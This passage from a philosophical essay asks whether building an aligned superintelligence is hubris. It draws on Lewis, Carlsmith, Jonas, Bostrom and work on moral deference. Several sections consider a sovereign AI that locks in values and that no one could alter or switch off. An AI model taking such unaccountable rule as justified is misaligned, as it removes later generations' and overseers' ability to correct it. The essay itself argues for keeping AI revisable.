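5. All that would remain is "I want". Nobody can debunk an impulse, since an impulse never claimed to be correct. But impulses come from heredity, digestion and the weather, so nature, which humanity thought it had conquered, would rule everyone through the conditioners.

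Educators had long tried to mould the young. Locke, for example, wanted children to have leaky shoes and no inclination for poetry. Lewis thought the obstinacy of real mothers, nurses and children had saved humanity from such plans. The older teachers were also bound by the morality they taught. Lewis compared these teachers to grown birds teaching young birds to fly, and the conditioners to a poultry-keeper who shapes his birds for purposes they know nothing about.

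Lewis did not assume that the conditioners would be wicked. He suspected that they would come to hate the people they made, but he called this a conjecture. He was more certain that any kind impulses they had would be a matter of luck, because they would have no reason to prefer kind impulses to any others. He charges them with hubris in the sense of trespass, because they place themselves above a law that binds everyone else.

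Lewis expected his critics to call him another enemy of progress. He answered with a joke about an Irishman who found that a new stove halved his fuel bill and concluded that two would heat his house without any fuel. Lewis's point was that explaining and controlling nature may bring benefits at every step until people try to explain and control their own judgment of what is worth having.

### Value lock-in

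The conditioners would have had trouble keeping their power, because children rebel, governments fall, and each set of planners would have to train its successors. A superintelligence could remove these obstacles. A computer can copy a goal exactly, store the copies in many places and compare them to catch errors. The machine need not age, and if it were a singleton, it would have no rival to overthrow it. The result could be *value lock-in*, a state in which one set of values governs the future and nobody can revise them.

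In *On the Abolition of Man* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds something like this "worryingly plausible", though far from certain. He argues that CEV's programmers resemble the conditioners, and that CEV would only share their influence with the rest of the present generation. Even a fair worldwide vote would leave a tiny minority deciding for everyone else. If the population stayed at eight billion for a million years and each person lived 80 years, there would be about 12,500 later people for every voter.

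Locking in bad values would be a disaster. Aristotle defended slavery, so even the best minds of ancient Athens might have made it permanent. But Lewis's second step also applies to good values. People in later ages might live well, but someone else would have decided how they live, and they could not decide otherwise.

Lewis's objection is more serious the more the machine fixes. A permanent ban on engineered plagues leaves later people far more freedom than a permanent idea of the good life does. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that each generation should be able to revoke what it inherited but not to stop the next from doing the same. This rule would itself be permanent, but it would leave everything else open to change. A generation that loved its own way of life and wanted to make it permanent could complain, but Lewis could hardly support it, since he objected to one generation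 fixing the values of later ones.

### Alice, Bob and the charge of tyranny

Carlsmith grants that people now alive could end up in the conditioners' position, but denies that this must make them tyrants, even if there is no Tao. In his main example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. You can divert the boulder to another button, which will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be glad to exist. Whichever of them is created will receive a wonderful machine, and you choose Bob because you know he will use it to make joy.

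On Lewis's account, Bob is weaker and less free because you decided in advance how he will use his machine. Carlsmith thinks that Bob is as free as anyone. Nobody threatens him, he can think for as long as he likes, and he chooses joy because he loves it. If you learned today that a powerful being had created you for the sake of the values you would have, you could still quit your job and join the circus, just as you could yesterday. This is compatibilism, the old position that a choice can be free even though it has causes outside the person. On this view, the maker's freedom does not reduce Bob's. You have also done nothing to Alice, because she never existed. If she had existed, breaking into her house and rewiring her brain would have wronged her.

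Carlsmith makes a similar objection to the first step of the argument. He argues that one person's gain in power need not be another's loss. An airline, for example, gives its customers another option, which is very different from bombing them. But he agrees that new tools often give some people new ways to dominate others.

Bob's case answers the charge of slavery well, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with other uses of the same power. Carlsmith himself imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Every copy is as free as Bob and just as glad to exist, so we need a reason other than slavery to object.

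Lock-in would also affect people whose values nobody had designed. Imagine Carol, born five centuries after the machine starts, who comes to want a kind of society that its values rule out. Even if she persuaded her neighbours, the machine would not allow the change. A locked-in regime has to prevent people from developing values like Carol's or overrule those who do. Compatibilism may excuse the prevention, but it doesn't defend overruling people, which is an ordinary restriction on what they can do.

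### Parents, first values and extrapolation

Parents also shape values without asking. Lewis considered a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. If the father believes it, he is giving the boy the best he has. If he merely finds brave sons useful, he is conditioning him. Carlsmith answers that if there is no Tao, Lewis's term for objective moral law, this reasoning makes every parent a conditioner. A small child has few settled values to respect, so parents have to create part of the person themselves. They cannot find out, before teaching a toddler to share, whether the child is at heart an egoist who would despise the lesson.

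The comparison shows that shaping someone's values is not wrong in itself. But parents also differ from conditioners in ways that have nothing to do with the Tao. Parents have limited skill at shaping values, they eventually die, and their children hear from other people. A grown child can reject everything they taught. A superintelligence with locked-in values might have none of these limits.

A second reply is that an AI has to have some values, so somebody must choose them. Carlsmith points out that no natural default exists, and that on Yudkowsky's view the easiest defaults, such as those of a company chasing quick profits, would kill everyone. Carlsmith also does not think that leaving the future to nature is automatically better, since nature produced smallpox and parasitic wasps. And if careful people decline to choose an AI's values, less careful people may choose them instead.

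This is a good reply to someone who wants to build a sovereign AI and leave its values to chance, but it does not show that anyone should build one. A designer could instead make a genie that carries out one task and stops. The genie would need some goals, but not a view of how people should live in a thousand years.

How someone changes another person's values matters too. Carlsmith would be happy for a paperclip-lover to try to convert him with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his brain cells directly. Developers train AI systems in roughly the second way, which may raise moral questions about the systems themselves. Carlsmith thinks people who deny moral truth can still care about consent and the freedom to walk away.

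The third reply is that extrapolation starts from values people already hold. Lewis accepted moral progress of this kind, and compared it to a great poet changing his language from within, out of love for it and an understanding of its spirit. He contrasted the poet with a theorist who would redesign the language's spelling for commercial convenience. CEV looks more like the poet's way, since it asks what people would want if they were more the people they wished to be. Lewis could have replied, as he did about instinct, that what people would want is only another fact about them. But Yudkowsky was at least trying not to exempt himself, as Lewis's conditioners do, since he meant to put his own values through the same process as everyone else's.

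Extrapolation does much less to limit the power of one generation over the next. Carol has a say only if the people alive at the start would, on reflection, have wanted to give her one. They might well have wanted that, but the decision would still have been theirs.

### Reverence and control

Carlsmith's *Deep Atheism and AI Risk* (2024) examines where the wish to steer the future comes from. Carlsmith uses "deep atheist" for someone who doesn't believe in God and also refuses to trust nature, or intelligence by itself, since a brilliant mind might want anything. His example is Yudkowsky, who wrote after his brother died at nineteen that he wanted to "remake the pattern of a world that permits this". In *Notes on deep atheism*, Nielsen (2025) observes that people often come to such distrust through tragedy or an encounter with nature's brutality rather than through argument.

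This is not obviously proud, since people have good reason to help themselves if nobody is coming to help. But Carlsmith's *When "Yang" Goes Wrong* (2024) describes how easily the attitude grows into a desire to control everything. Carlsmith uses the Chinese terms *yang* for the active, controlling side of life and *yin* for the receptive side. His example is the blogger Scott Alexander, who feared that competition would gradually force everyone to give up whatever they valued to gain power. Alexander wanted to "install a Gardener over the entire universe" who would look after human values. He answered the charge of hubris by writing, "I do not have enough hubris not to try to kill God." By God he meant the blind forces that now control the world, and he thought it arrogant to expect them to leave us unharmed.

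Carlsmith shares much of the fear, but he notices that the people who hold it start to resemble the AIs they fear. Both want to control the universe, and each objects mainly to the other's values. People usually distrust anyone who seeks that much power, whatever their aims, and they have good reason to after the twentieth century. He adds that someone who would accept power if it came legitimately and without moral compromise is very different from someone who tries to become a dictator.

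In *On Green* (2024), Carlsmith tries to describe what total control would leave out. The title comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which green is the colour of nature and tradition. His favourite example is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who could use magic to keep off the rain but lets it fall. Carlsmith thinks a reason for such restraint would remain even with far more knowledge and power, so it need not be the caution of someone who knows too little or the resignation of someone too weak to do more.

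Part of it is respect. Casually cutting down an ancient redwood for lumber seems wrong to him, though he can't fit the feeling into any standard moral theory. Another part is joy in things one has not mastered. Surfers need a wave they don't control, and people want those they love to be able to surprise them. "What is love if you can design your lover?" he asks. If he is right, people who could control everything might lose some of what they wanted that control for.

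Carlsmith still expects a good future to be far better than the present, even if some such pleasures disappear, and he worries that reverence for the way things are becomes an excuse for tolerating disease and death. Much of the loss also seems avoidable, since a machine that can stop the rain can also let it fall. People would then know that the machine had allowed the rain, but that would be a smaller loss than having no weather at all.

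### The given and the made

The philosopher Michael Sandel turned a similar reverence into a moral argument. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he objected to parents using genetic engineering to design their children, more because it expresses a drive to mastery than because it might harm the child. He thought parents should stay open to what they have not chosen. He also argued that people who see their talents as gifts have a reason to share with the less fortunate, because they know they did not earn their luck. Sandel accepted medicine that heals, and he thought one could appreciate life as a gift without believing in God.

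Unlike a child's traits, a superintelligence's values would not come to its designers as a gift, because the designers would have to choose or train every one of them. Sandel's argument applies better to the people who would live with the machine. If it arranged their abilities, temperaments and meetings with one another, very little in their lives would be unchosen. The argument would apply less well if the machine cured malaria and otherwise left them alone.

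In a 2007 paper discussed in Gyrus's *On Ray Brassier and Prometheanism*, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy made a broader claim about plans to remake human beings through nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. He argued that traditional ideas of the sacred both set limits to human life and gave it meaning. In his account, when modern people replaced the sacred with science, they lost their sense of limits and with it their ability to make sense of suffering. On this view, a good life depends on a balance between what people make and what they are given, including their mortality.

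Ray Brassier, a philosopher who wants to rehabilitate Prometheus, replied in a 2013 talk in New York. He considered the balance between the given and the made a leftover from theology that should not limit what people try to change. He was especially suspicious of attempts to find meaning in pain: "Be very wary when people tell you you're suffering for a reason." He argued that reason grew out of physical processes, so people can work out rules for themselves without a sacred boundary. He did not think technological disasters discredited the wish to foresee and control. Gyrus objects that Brassier refuses to excuse suffering for the sake of meaning but then excuses it for the sake of progress.

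Brassier is right that we have no reason to keep something merely because it is given, as smallpox was. Carlsmith similarly notes that nature includes whatever people do, even making styrofoam and logging, so it gives them no guidance about what to choose. But Brassier's argument also counts against lock-in, because the machine's values would be part of the given for anyone born afterwards, as fixed as mortality is now. A Promethean who rejects every inherited limit cannot consistently impose one on later generations.

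### Whether the argument needs moral realism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Lewis was a realist, though he said he was not arguing for God. Carlsmith leans against realism but takes it seriously, and he agrees that if there is a Tao, it would be terrible to lose sight of it. He complains that Lewis tries to frighten people into accepting realism. Even if tyranny followed from the absence of moral truth, that would not be evidence that moral truth exists.

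The first three steps of Lewis's argument do not depend on a theory of value. Whether or not there are moral facts, a few people in one generation could fix how everyone afterwards lives. The last two steps depend on the claim that someone who stops believing in moral facts has only impulses left, and here Carlsmith has the better argument. A woman who could make her descendants love cruelty can refuse because she loves kindness. Lewis would say that she cannot appeal to her love of kindness when that love is itself in question. But being able to change what she loves does not stop her from loving kindness now. Similarly, someone who could redefine "dog" to mean cats can still talk sensibly about dogs today.

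Moral realism would not remove the danger either. A ruler who believed in moral truth but was slightly wrong about it could lock in his mistake, and he might be less willing than a sceptic to doubt himself. Even if his values were correct, he would not be justified in forcing them into people's heads, just as Christians, in Carlsmith's example, need not endorse inquisitions.

Moral realism would help most if any sufficiently intelligent mind discovered what is good and acted on it, because the designers would then not have to choose the machine's values. Carlsmith imagines an AI built to make paperclips that takes up moral philosophy and is delighted to learn about friendship and beauty. Few realists count on intelligence having this effect. A mind might know what is good but not care, like a person who agrees that he ought to give to charity but keeps the money.

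Lewis wanted a law that binds both rulers and ruled, because he thought that all rule is tyranny without one. People who don't believe in such a law can still ask rulers to answer to those they rule. Later generations can hold rulers to account for decisions made before they were born only if those decisions can still be changed. A superintelligence that later generations could alter or switch off would avoid much of Lewis's charge. If they could do neither, its makers would have ruled them without their consent, even if its values were good.

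## Hans Jonas's case against technological utopia

Lewis worried about who would decide what later people valued. Hans Jonas (1903–1993) started from a more basic duty to make sure that there are later people and that they can live as human beings. Jonas, whose work Keiper and Schulman drew on, was a German-born Jewish philosopher who left Germany when the Nazis took power, returned in 1945 as a soldier in the British army, and later taught in New York. His best-known book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, appeared in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. It discusses pollution, nuclear power, genetic engineering and automation, and it was later readers who applied it to superintelligence. The book is still relevant to aligned superintelligence because Jonas thought technology was most dangerous when it succeeded.

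### A duty to people who do not exist yet

In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that all earlier ethics dealt with people alive at the same time. "Love thy neighbor as thyself" concerns a neighbour who is alive now, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for effects that appeared centuries later. This was reasonable while human power was small. In Sophocles's *Antigone*, the chorus marvels at people who plough the earth every year, but the earth stays "unwearied". Modern technology can alter the whole planet, and its effects build on one another, so Jonas thought ethics needed a rule for the distant future.

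Jonas's rule is that the effects of our actions must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He contrasted it with Kant's test, under which I must be able to will, without contradicting myself, that everyone act on my principle. A generation could consistently choose to enjoy itself and let humanity end, so Jonas thought the duty to keep humanity going needed a basis in metaphysics, in an account of why there ought to be human beings at all.

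A superintelligence that killed everyone would break the rule. An aligned one might make humanity safer than it has ever been, so the case against it depends almost entirely on the word "genuine", which Jonas was reluctant to define. He wrote in the book that the task was to keep open what people might become, rather than to preserve one particular image of the human being, which is close to the objection to value lock-in. His clearest examples of violations, from the 1972 essay, include drugs that make schoolchildren want to learn and electrodes that produce contentment when there is nothing to be content about. He thought such methods move people from "responsible subjects to programmed behavior systems". By this standard, a machine would break the rule if it kept the peace by adjusting people's brains, but not if it only cured malaria.

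### Fear and the forbidden bet

Jonas wanted to protect something he could not fully define, so he proposed a *heuristics of fear*, a rough method of using fear to discover what matters. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) explains in *Heurystyka strachu* that, on this view, we recognise what matters when we see that it is at stake. Someone who can't say what privacy is may find out by imagining a camera in every room. Jonas therefore thought we had a duty to picture the remote effects of technology. He thought we also had a duty to let the picture move us, because fear for people not yet born doesn't come as readily as fear for ourselves.

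Jonas also used fear to guide decisions. When the stakes are high enough, he wanted bad forecasts to count for more than good ones. He ruled out entirely any gamble that would make the "existence or essence of man as a whole" into "a stake in the hazards of action", as quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*.

Suppose a laboratory thinks its machine has a 99% chance of ending disease and poverty and a 1% chance of ending humanity. An expected-value calculation will favour going ahead if the benefits are large enough. Jonas would refuse however large they were, because humanity can live without the greatest good but could not survive the greatest evil.

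Jonas's argument supports people who fear misaligned AI at least as much as it supports humanist critics. Yudkowsky, who has come to favour a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work, could adopt it unchanged. The ban on risking humanity's *existence* concerns cases where alignment fails. Only the ban on risking its *essence* could apply to an aligned machine, and a critic who relies on that ban has to show that something essential would be lost.

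The usual objection to the heuristics of fear is that it can be used to forbid anything. One can describe a catastrophe that follows from a new vaccine, and another that follows from not having it. Jonas saw part of the problem. He conceded that knowledge of what is merely possible seems useless for applying principles to politics, and he meant the rule for threats to humanity as a whole. But even serious forecasts of that kind can be wrong. In 1979 he wrote that, even by the most optimistic calculations, solar cells would only ease the energy problem, but solar power has since become one of the cheapest sources of electricity.

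Refusing to build a superintelligence could also endanger humanity, for example if the machine would remove a 2% chance that an engineered plague kills everyone, at a 1% risk of its own. Jonas left some room for this case, since he allowed desperate risks to prevent the worst but not to gain the best. He would have had to consider the argument that we need a superintelligence to survive, though he could have dismissed a mere promise of paradise. The survival argument still requires evidence that no safer protection exists.

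### When success is the danger

Francis Bacon, the early seventeenth-century English philosopher, taught that knowledge is power. Jonas used the name "Baconian programme" for the plan to master nature through knowledge and use that mastery to improve human life. He thought the programme was dangerous because it had worked so well. Its economic success meant more goods for less labour, but also a much greater drain on the earth's resources. Its biological success meant that many more people lived and needed those goods. Jonas wrote that a growing population has to demand more, while one of constant size could at some point decide it had enough.

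From this he drew a general account of power in three degrees. The first is power over nature, which people once thought inexhaustible. This turned into a second power, which took control away from its users and drove them to keep using it. *The Notion of Power in Hans Jonas’ Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (Rosół, 2020) quotes at length from the English edition, in which Jonas called this the "self-feeding compulsion of power to its progressive exercise". He thought people now needed a third power, over the second, so that they could limit themselves before nature limited them.

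Rosół reads the second degree as the use of tools, which some animals share. Jonas's own passage describes a narrower and more alarming condition, in which competition pushes people to keep expanding their technology. A beaver doesn't have to build a bigger dam every year to keep up with other beavers, but a company that would prefer to develop AI slowly may hurry because it expects its rivals to. This can happen without bad motives or faulty machines. Jonas wrote in 1972 that "If nothing succeeds like success, nothing also entraps like success." He also thought success narrows people's idea of themselves, until they see a human being mainly as someone who makes things and prepares to make more.

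### Superintelligence as a bid for power over power

Jonas thought that only greater power could master technological power that had escaped human control, and he did not recommend a retreat from technology. He believed this greater power would have to come from society, because no individual's insight, conscience or fear was strong enough. He did not look for it in a machine, but an aligned superintelligence would do much of the job he described. Bostrom's good singleton and Alexander's "Gardener" are both meant to stop rivals from pushing one another to go further.

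Whether such a machine would be the power Jonas wanted depends on who controls it. An obedient AI of the kind Suleyman proposes would increase the power that already needs controlling, since each owner would feel pressure to use it before a rival did. A sovereign AI could restrain all the owners, but Jonas wanted people to regain control of their own power and limit themselves, and people restrained by an AI would have done neither.

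As a middle course, governments might agree to ban certain viruses and use an AI to inspect laboratories, under a treaty that they could later amend. They would then be limiting themselves with technical help. Jonas had no objection in principle to powerful tools, and said that nuclear fusion would be a welcome gift if people used it with restraint. Rosół suggests a similar test, under which devices are good if they make it easier to regain control over technological progress and evil if they make it harder. The AI inspector could pass this test, but an AI ruler that nobody could switch off would fail it, even if it were benevolent.

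Recent scholars have applied Jonas's principle that responsibility grows with power more directly to AI. Ngono (2024) uses his ethics to ask whether humanity should hand over some or all of its responsibility to AI, and answers that AI's success should increase human responsibility instead. Wojewoda (2025) draws on Jonas and the philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg to examine moral responsibility in a world of intelligent machines. One theme is *adiaphorization*, the process by which people come to treat a moral matter as morally neutral.

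Ngono's conclusion fits today's systems well, because people can still change or withdraw them. It is harder to apply to a sovereign. Its builders would have enormous power, and so enormous responsibility, until they gave up the off switch. After that, nobody would have the power and so, by Jonas's principle, nobody would have the responsibility. The builders would have ended human responsibility on that scale for everyone after them, which is probably the strongest charge of hubris that Jonas's work supports against a machine that works.

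### Leisure without necessity

Jonas also asked whether people should want what the machines were supposed to bring. His main opponent here was Ernst Bloch, a German Marxist philosopher who looked forward in *The Principle of Hope* to a society without classes or drudgery. Marx had written that the realm of freedom begins where work imposed by necessity ends. Bloch imagined people filling that freedom with "active leisure", in which everyone's hobby would become a profession. De Oliveira and Guimarães (2016) point out in *A dimensão utópica da técnica moderna* that Jonas criticised the Baconian and Marxist utopias together. He thought Marxists had inherited Bacon's programme and promised to carry it out better than capitalism could.

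Jonas first argued that the planet could not support the abundance of a technological utopia. Even limitless fusion energy would end up as heat, and the earth can only get rid of so much of it. But he thought it a mistake to rely on this argument alone, because people who believed that the utopian ideal was right and that only physics prevented it would despise the lives they actually had. So he also asked what people would do all day if utopia were achieved.

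Jonas thought that a few people would still have useful work in a technological utopia, and he listed technicians, researchers, doctors, teachers and some gifted artists. He wrote that the rest would be shut out of useful work more than freed from it. A superintelligence would presumably shut out the technicians and doctors as well. Jonas thought a hobby could not replace useful work, for three reasons.

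Jonas's first objection is that a hobby would lose its spontaneity if it became a full-time occupation. He once met a chemist who talked about growing roses with such passion that Jonas doubted his devotion to chemistry. A few years later the man won a Nobel Prize for his work in chemistry. Part of the pleasure of the roses was that nothing depended on them. If he had been obliged to grow them full-time, it could have been as tedious as any other job.

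Jonas's second objection is that people would lose their freedom. A state that pays for the potter's kiln and the metalworker's lathe will want a say in who gets them. It will also fear what idle people might do. Jonas imagined officials who tested applicants, assigned hobbies and checked that people practised them, under the rule that anyone without a hobby would not eat.

The third is a loss of reality. Everyone would know that it made no difference whether they did their work well or badly, or put it off until next year. Jonas thought no serious person could be happy for long in an obvious pretence. He compared a Phoenician trader, who sailed through storms to unknown coasts for profit, with someone who sails for sport, and argued that the trader's worries were no less dignified. In his view, people are free when they struggle with necessity and win something from it. Without necessity,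 freedom becomes like a force that meets no resistance. He expected people in utopia to start hoping for an earthquake or a fire, and he remembered how eagerly well-off young Germans had welcomed the First World War.

Jonas doubted that having one another would be enough to fill people's lives in Bloch's utopia. He accepted that love and jealousy would remain serious, but he thought that friends care about something in the world together, and that a married couple face a lifetime of needs together. If they had nothing to deal with except each other, he argued, their relationships would become parasitic.

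The argument about lost freedom is the weakest of these when the provider is an aligned superintelligence, because a machine that can give everyone a kiln doesn't need to ration them. The loss of spontaneity would affect only people who felt obliged to keep up their hobbies. The loss of reality is much harder to avoid, since it follows from the machine's ability to do everything better than people can.

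Jonas's argument does not require him to defend hardship. His father, the eldest of nine children, gave up the university education he had dreamed of to provide dowries for his sisters and pay for his brothers' studies, and he grieved over it all his life. Jonas admired the sacrifice, but he thought that public support for talented children could prevent such disappointments without any utopia. It is not clear where he would have stopped, since each hardship that people remove seems worth removing, and enough such improvements lead to the world he thought undignified.

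### Bostrom's answer in *Deep Utopia*

Bostrom took up the same problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved every practical problem. He accepts more of Jonas's premise than Bloch did. Machines could replace people's efforts at home as well as at work. If a pill kept you fit and a robot raised your children better than you could, you would lose the practical reasons for exercising and much of parenting.

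Bostrom replies that usefulness is only one of the things that make a life good. Pleasure, the experience of beauty, and activities worth doing for their own sake don't depend on it. People can also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by the rules, so a machine that put it there for him would be no help. Other purposes would survive because they require a particular person, as when a friend wants you at her wedding.

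The wedding example answers Jonas's third argument well, because it matters whether you go. The golf example answers it less completely. The game's difficulty is real once you accept the rules, but you can quit at any time, which a trader caught in a storm could not do.

Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the late 1990s, yet people still play in enormous numbers and care whether they win. This is some evidence against Jonas's prediction that people would lose their enjoyment once they knew their efforts were superfluous. But chess players also have jobs, illnesses and children to worry about, and Jonas never denied that games are enjoyable alongside a serious life. Happy retired people are weak evidence for the same reason, since most of them remember having been needed, and nobody has yet observed a whole society that grew up without necessity.

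A well-designed machine might leave some necessities alone, as in Yudkowsky's world of stable background rules. Crops could still fail, and neighbours would still have to help each other. Jonas might have objected that a famine the machine could end at any moment is only another game. But if people actually starved, most of us would think the machine had failed them. The necessities worth leaving are therefore probably mild, and it is uncertain whether mild ones would be enough for the dignity Jonas had in mind.

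### The human being who is already here

Bloch summed up his view of history in the formula "S is not yet P", where S is humanity and P is what humanity ought to be. He believed that everything so far has been prehistory, that the true human being has yet to appear, and that great works of art matter partly as early glimpses of what is coming.

Jonas objected to technological utopia because he thought the true human being had always existed, capable of both good and evil, and that this ambiguity was part of being human, not a defect to be corrected over the course of history. He recalled standing before a Madonna by Giovanni Bellini in the sacristy of a church in Venice and feeling that he was seeing a moment of perfection, which didn't need a better future to complete it. He held that every generation is an end in itself, so treating the living as raw material for better people is wrong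 even if those people arrive. He also feared that people who believed in a perfect future would sacrifice almost anyone for it.

Jonas's argument applies most directly to people who want to redesign humanity. *Technology as a Threat to the Image of Human Being* (de Oliveira, 2025) uses it against biotechnology, arguing that the programme of perfecting human beings goes ahead without any image of the human being as its reference. The argument applies less directly to CEV. CEV's appeal to the people we wish we were sounds a little like Bloch, but Yudkowsky did not plan to replace living people with a finished product. Jonas's objection would become serious if the machine treated people's present wants as only a rough draft of their real wishes.

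Suarez Muller replies on Bloch's behalf that Jonas was wrong to separate responsibility from utopia, and defends a "real utopianism" that draws on Bloch and the philosopher Martin Buber. People can learn from fear what to avoid, but they also need some idea of what to build. Jonas could accept modest improvements of this kind. He objected to the belief that life before utopia falls short of being human.

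### A well-intentioned tyranny

One part of Jonas's book is hard to reconcile with rejecting benevolent machine rule. He thought democracies favour present interests because the unborn have no vote, and that saving the future might require sacrifices a majority would never choose. He therefore considered the advantages of "a benevolent tyranny" that acted on a correct understanding of the danger, and asked whether communist governments might provide one. He even considered a version of Plato's noble lie, in which rulers would impose austerity while letting citizens believe they were working towards utopia. He wrote that the thought did not frighten him, and that he expected people to call him cynical.

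Jonas had reservations about this. He said it would be better, morally and practically, if people accepted the sacrifices knowingly, and he doubted that real communist states would behave as his argument required. He was right to doubt it, since the Soviet Union drained much of the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton. He could not work out where an elite wise enough to protect the future would come from, or how it would get power.

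An aligned superintelligence would solve both parts of that problem. It would be better informed than any party committee, have no family to favor, and be able to plan for centuries. Someone who was willing to consider rule by a few wise officials can't reject the machine just because nobody elected it. It would not need the noble lie if it could protect the future without making anyone poorer.

Jonas could still argue that his tyranny differs from rule by a friendly superintelligence in purpose and duration. He imagined it as an emergency measure to prevent disaster, and he gave up the hope of human fulfilment that a friendly superintelligence would revive. He also held that every government is responsible for keeping future politics possible, and one of his models of responsibility was parenthood, which ends as a task when the child grows up. A human tyranny can meet this standard unintentionally,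 because tyrants die and their successors quarrel, but a superintelligence would have to choose to give power back while people still knew how to use it.

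## Whether handing moral judgment to a good AI destroys virtue

Jonas's emergency rulers were supposed to give power back eventually, which assumes that people would still know how to use it. Many virtue ethicists, who study good character more than rules or results, would doubt that people still knew how after a few generations of excellent machine guidance. Their objection applies to Bostrom's oracle as well as his sovereign, because a machine that only answers questions could shape people's characters as much as a ruler could if people always did what it said. The objection is about harm, but it becomes a charge of hubris if the builders think they can give people goodness, which on this view people can only acquire for themselves.

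### Practical wisdom and three ways to delegate

Aristotle's word *phronesis*, usually translated as "practical wisdom", means the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act well on it. He thought good character came from practice, just as people become builders by building. He also thought a person can do a just act without doing it as a just person does, knowingly and for its own sake. A correct instruction is enough to get the act right, but it doesn't give the person who follows it a just character.

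Suppose Nadia's father is dying, and the shop he spent forty years building has just gone bankrupt. She has to decide whether to tell him. An AI with excellent judgment could help her in three ways:

- *It gives advice.* It points out that her father has asked about the shop twice this week and will probably hear the news from his brother. Nadia sees the point and decides to tell him.
- *It decides.* It answers "tell him tomorrow morning", and she does so without knowing why.
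- *It sets the standard.* Nadia has always believed that comfort matters more than truth at a deathbed. The AI disagrees, and she changes her mind only because it disagrees.

Nadia's father hears the same news in each case, but she does less and less of the judging. Howell (2012) drew similar distinctions in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, where he imagined an app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. He defined deference as holding a belief because someone else holds it, so Nadia doesn't defer when she takes advice and sees the reason for it. He had no general complaint about deferring on facts, such as how long her father has to live. He was more troubled by someone who lets a priest weigh values the two of them already share, especially if the person can't tell how the priest weighs them. He thought taking the values themselves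 from the priest was worst.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would be an extreme case of handing over moral judgment, because nobody could follow the calculation that led from their own values to its verdicts. If those verdicts were far enough from what people want now, they would find it hard to distinguish the process from being given new values.

### The dispute over moral testimony

Philosophers debated this before chatbots existed, under the name *moral testimony*, which means being told what is right or wrong. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls it "pure" when it comes without reasons, as in "it is wrong to eat animals". In an example from *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, Melanie knows every relevant fact about meat that Maggie knows. Melanie asks only for Maggie's verdict, not her arguments, and adopts it. Most people feel that something has gone wrong here. Sarah McGrath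 treated this reaction as a "datum" that a theory of morality has to explain.

McGrath thought the unease about moral deference was a particular puzzle for moral realists. In an example from *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, nobody minds if Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia because a friend who knows geography told him so. If there are also moral facts, it is unclear why he shouldn't learn them from an expert in the same way.

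One explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify. Hills answers that this difficulty gives people just as much reason to doubt themselves, yet they still think it important to make up their own minds. A critic of *aligned* superintelligence can't use the explanation anyway, because they have already granted that the machine's judgment is good.

Hills's own explanation is that testimony can pass on moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and work out the verdict from the reasons. They can also do this in similar cases that are new to them. If Nadia has only heard "tell him tomorrow morning", she may not know what to do for an uncle with dementia who would forget the news and grieve afresh each time he heard it. Hills compares understanding to practical know-how,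 which people mostly have to gain by practice. She also thinks that an act has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change merely because someone told him to acts rightly, but his act lacks full moral worth.

Howell puts the fault in the person's character instead. His example is Gary, who wants to do the right thing but distrusts his own intuitions, so he looks up every moral question in an app and follows its answer. Howell finds nothing wrong with Gary's actions and considers his effort to get them right a virtue. But Gary's kindness and honesty, if he has any, play no part in what he does. He might give money to the poor on the app's advice and feel only the loss of the money.

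Other philosophers think the problem is small or imaginary. Hills's survey describes several of their arguments. Julia Markovits holds that a patient who takes a medicine on good medical advice can do the right thing for the right reason, so someone who follows good moral advice can too. Paulina Sliwa argues that the examples mislead us, and that we are really uneasy about people who don't know that killing is wrong, who trust one side of a controversial question, or who want to avoid responsibility. Karen Jones describes Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it, and argues that he should trust women's judgment about what is sexist. Richard Chappell, in *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants that understanding is valuable but says that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad.

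David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people are sometimes obliged to defer to a moral expert because they have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong. Suppose Nadia would get 80 of the next 100 hard decisions right alone and the AI would get 99 right. If she insists on using her own judgment, she will make 19 more mistakes, and many of them will harm other people. Letting others suffer so that she can develop her own character doesn't seem very virtuous.

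Enoch's argument seems right when a single decision could do serious harm. It is weaker when a mistake would do little harm and teach something, which is why parents let children settle some of their own quarrels. Neither Hills nor Howell claims that people should never defer, and Hills thinks that some people should do as they are told, just as someone who can't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't imitate a person who can. The debate about testimony therefore doesn't show that good advice destroys virtue. To show that, a critic needs to explain how years of deferring affect people.

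### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has given the best-known account of the long-term danger. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) wrote about autonomous systems and the "moral deskilling" of the military, and two years later she extended the idea to civilian life. She compared it to what happened to machinists, whose craft knowledge lost its economic value when factories automated their work, so people had less reason to learn it. Moral skills also need occasions for practice. If a robot looks after an elderly man, his daughter is spared much tedious work but may lose a chance to learn patience.

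Vallor didn't think the loss was inevitable. Automation had created new skills as well as destroying old ones, and she thought technology could improve moral skills too, although markets and culture were not pushing it that way. When the University of Oslo announced one of her talks, it asked whether AI should be humane towards us or help us become more humane ourselves. Even a perfectly humane AI sovereign could fail to make us more humane.

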